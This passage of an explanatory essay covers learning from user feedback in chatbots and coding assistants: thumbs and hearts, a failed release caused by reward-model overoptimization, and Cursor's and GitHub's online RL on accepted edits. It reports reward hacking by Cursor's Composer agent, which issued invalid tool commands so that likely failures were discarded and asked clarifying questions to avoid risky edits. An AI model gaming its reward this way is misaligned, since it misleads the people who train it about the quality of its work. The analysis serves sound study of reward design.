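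Some of the four faults are more dangerous than others, because a chatbot can earn a higher score by adding good wishes or by answering too soon. It can't change what the user asked or how the last turn went, and all the candidate replies to a prompt share that history. Differences in base rates between prompts therefore mostly waste the reward model's capacity, unless the chatbot learns to steer people towards romance. BCO's weights for different kinds of prompt are meant to address this problem, but Nie and colleagues don't report trying anything similar.

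### What failed in version 12

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12 as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but version 12 raised its breadth by 0.05% and lowered its depth by 2.9%.

Before releasing a version, the team checked how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated. Emoji use had also jumped, though it was high in version 11 too, one of the most successful versions.

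The account shows that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model failed, which can also happen when the reward model is trained on comparisons. It doesn't show that thumbs caused the failure. The win rates came from preference models trained on annotators' comparisons, and Nie and colleagues never say that thumbs or any other user signal formed part of version 12's reward, although the way they cite the failure suggests it.

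The team now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. The three later versions did well, but the limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on a single failure.

### A smaller role for thumbs

Annotators' preferences became the main reward. Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two replies. The team could control the quality and mix of these comparisons, but it considered user signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

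The team still used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation as additional scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. In this procedure, a model writes several replies to a real user's prompt, and the team keeps the best-scoring one if it clears a threshold. The next version of the model learns to imitate the kept replies.

Picking the best of several replies isn't safe in itself, since Han and colleagues picked the best of four and still got the goodbyes. They repeated this selection throughout training, with P[Love] as the reward on its own prompts. The character team, by contrast, rebuilt its collection of replies once per version and relied mainly on annotators' preferences. This lighter pressure probably made thumbs ratings tolerable.

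Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up, while Nie and colleagues tested both and kept thumbs-up. Rewarding continuation has the opposite bias to rewarding hearts, because it favors replies that keep people talking. Choosing model versions by engagement could also favor longer conversations, and neither team reports whether longer conversations left people more satisfied.

Training on comparisons also made it harder to find prompts that the chatbot handled badly. The character team first looked for prompts with low average scores, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because the preference model gave systematically lower scores to long conversations. Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, so a low score needn't mean a bad reply. The team switched to choosing prompts whose replies varied most in score.

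Annotators' judgments were noisy too. On test pairs judged by one person, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three people agreed, it raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. The single judgments could still be used for training, but a test made from them would have hidden most of the improvement.

The team also found that prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement depth than prompts from older versions. This supports refreshing the data, but it concerns what people ask rather than how they rate, so it doesn't test whether their standards rise. Neither report tracks individual users to see whether they give less feedback over time.

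### Coding assistants learn from accepted edits

Coding assistants get feedback more often. When an assistant suggests a change, the programmer either presses a key to accept it or carries on without it. Unlike sending a heart, this choice is part of the work, so almost every suggestion produces feedback.

Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) claimed that learning from programmers' behavior helped its code completion as much as doubling the model's size would have. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give more detail about Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

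$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code. The method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but the figures don't show that the model wrote better code.

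Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of quality.

Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to exploit its reward. One was to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples containing them. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, attempting the task earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

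Cursor's agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Meta's chatbots, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions. Both behaviors resulted from how the rewards treated questions, and neither is strong evidence of whether users wanted to be asked.

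GitHub has been more cautious with its Copilot assistant. In November 2025, it described training the model behind its edit suggestions with a large language model as the grader. It used the rates at which programmers accepted or hid suggestions to decide which version to release. Over the summer, it had tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace its May model. In A/B tests, the November release raised the acceptance rate by 26.5% while showing 24.5% fewer suggestions.

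*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a reward more closely tied to users. An AI agent repeatedly compared the grader's verdicts with programmers' reactions to past suggestions and rewrote the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, measured on the same examples that guided the changes. Programmers' choices shape the grader's standard, but the model can't earn a reward directly from a click.

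There is good reason for the distance, because programmers' reactions to suggestions depend on more than the model's code. Microsoft cut dismissals by 22.4% without changing the model, by stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that acceptance depends on the programmer's habits, the project and the working environment, as well as the code.
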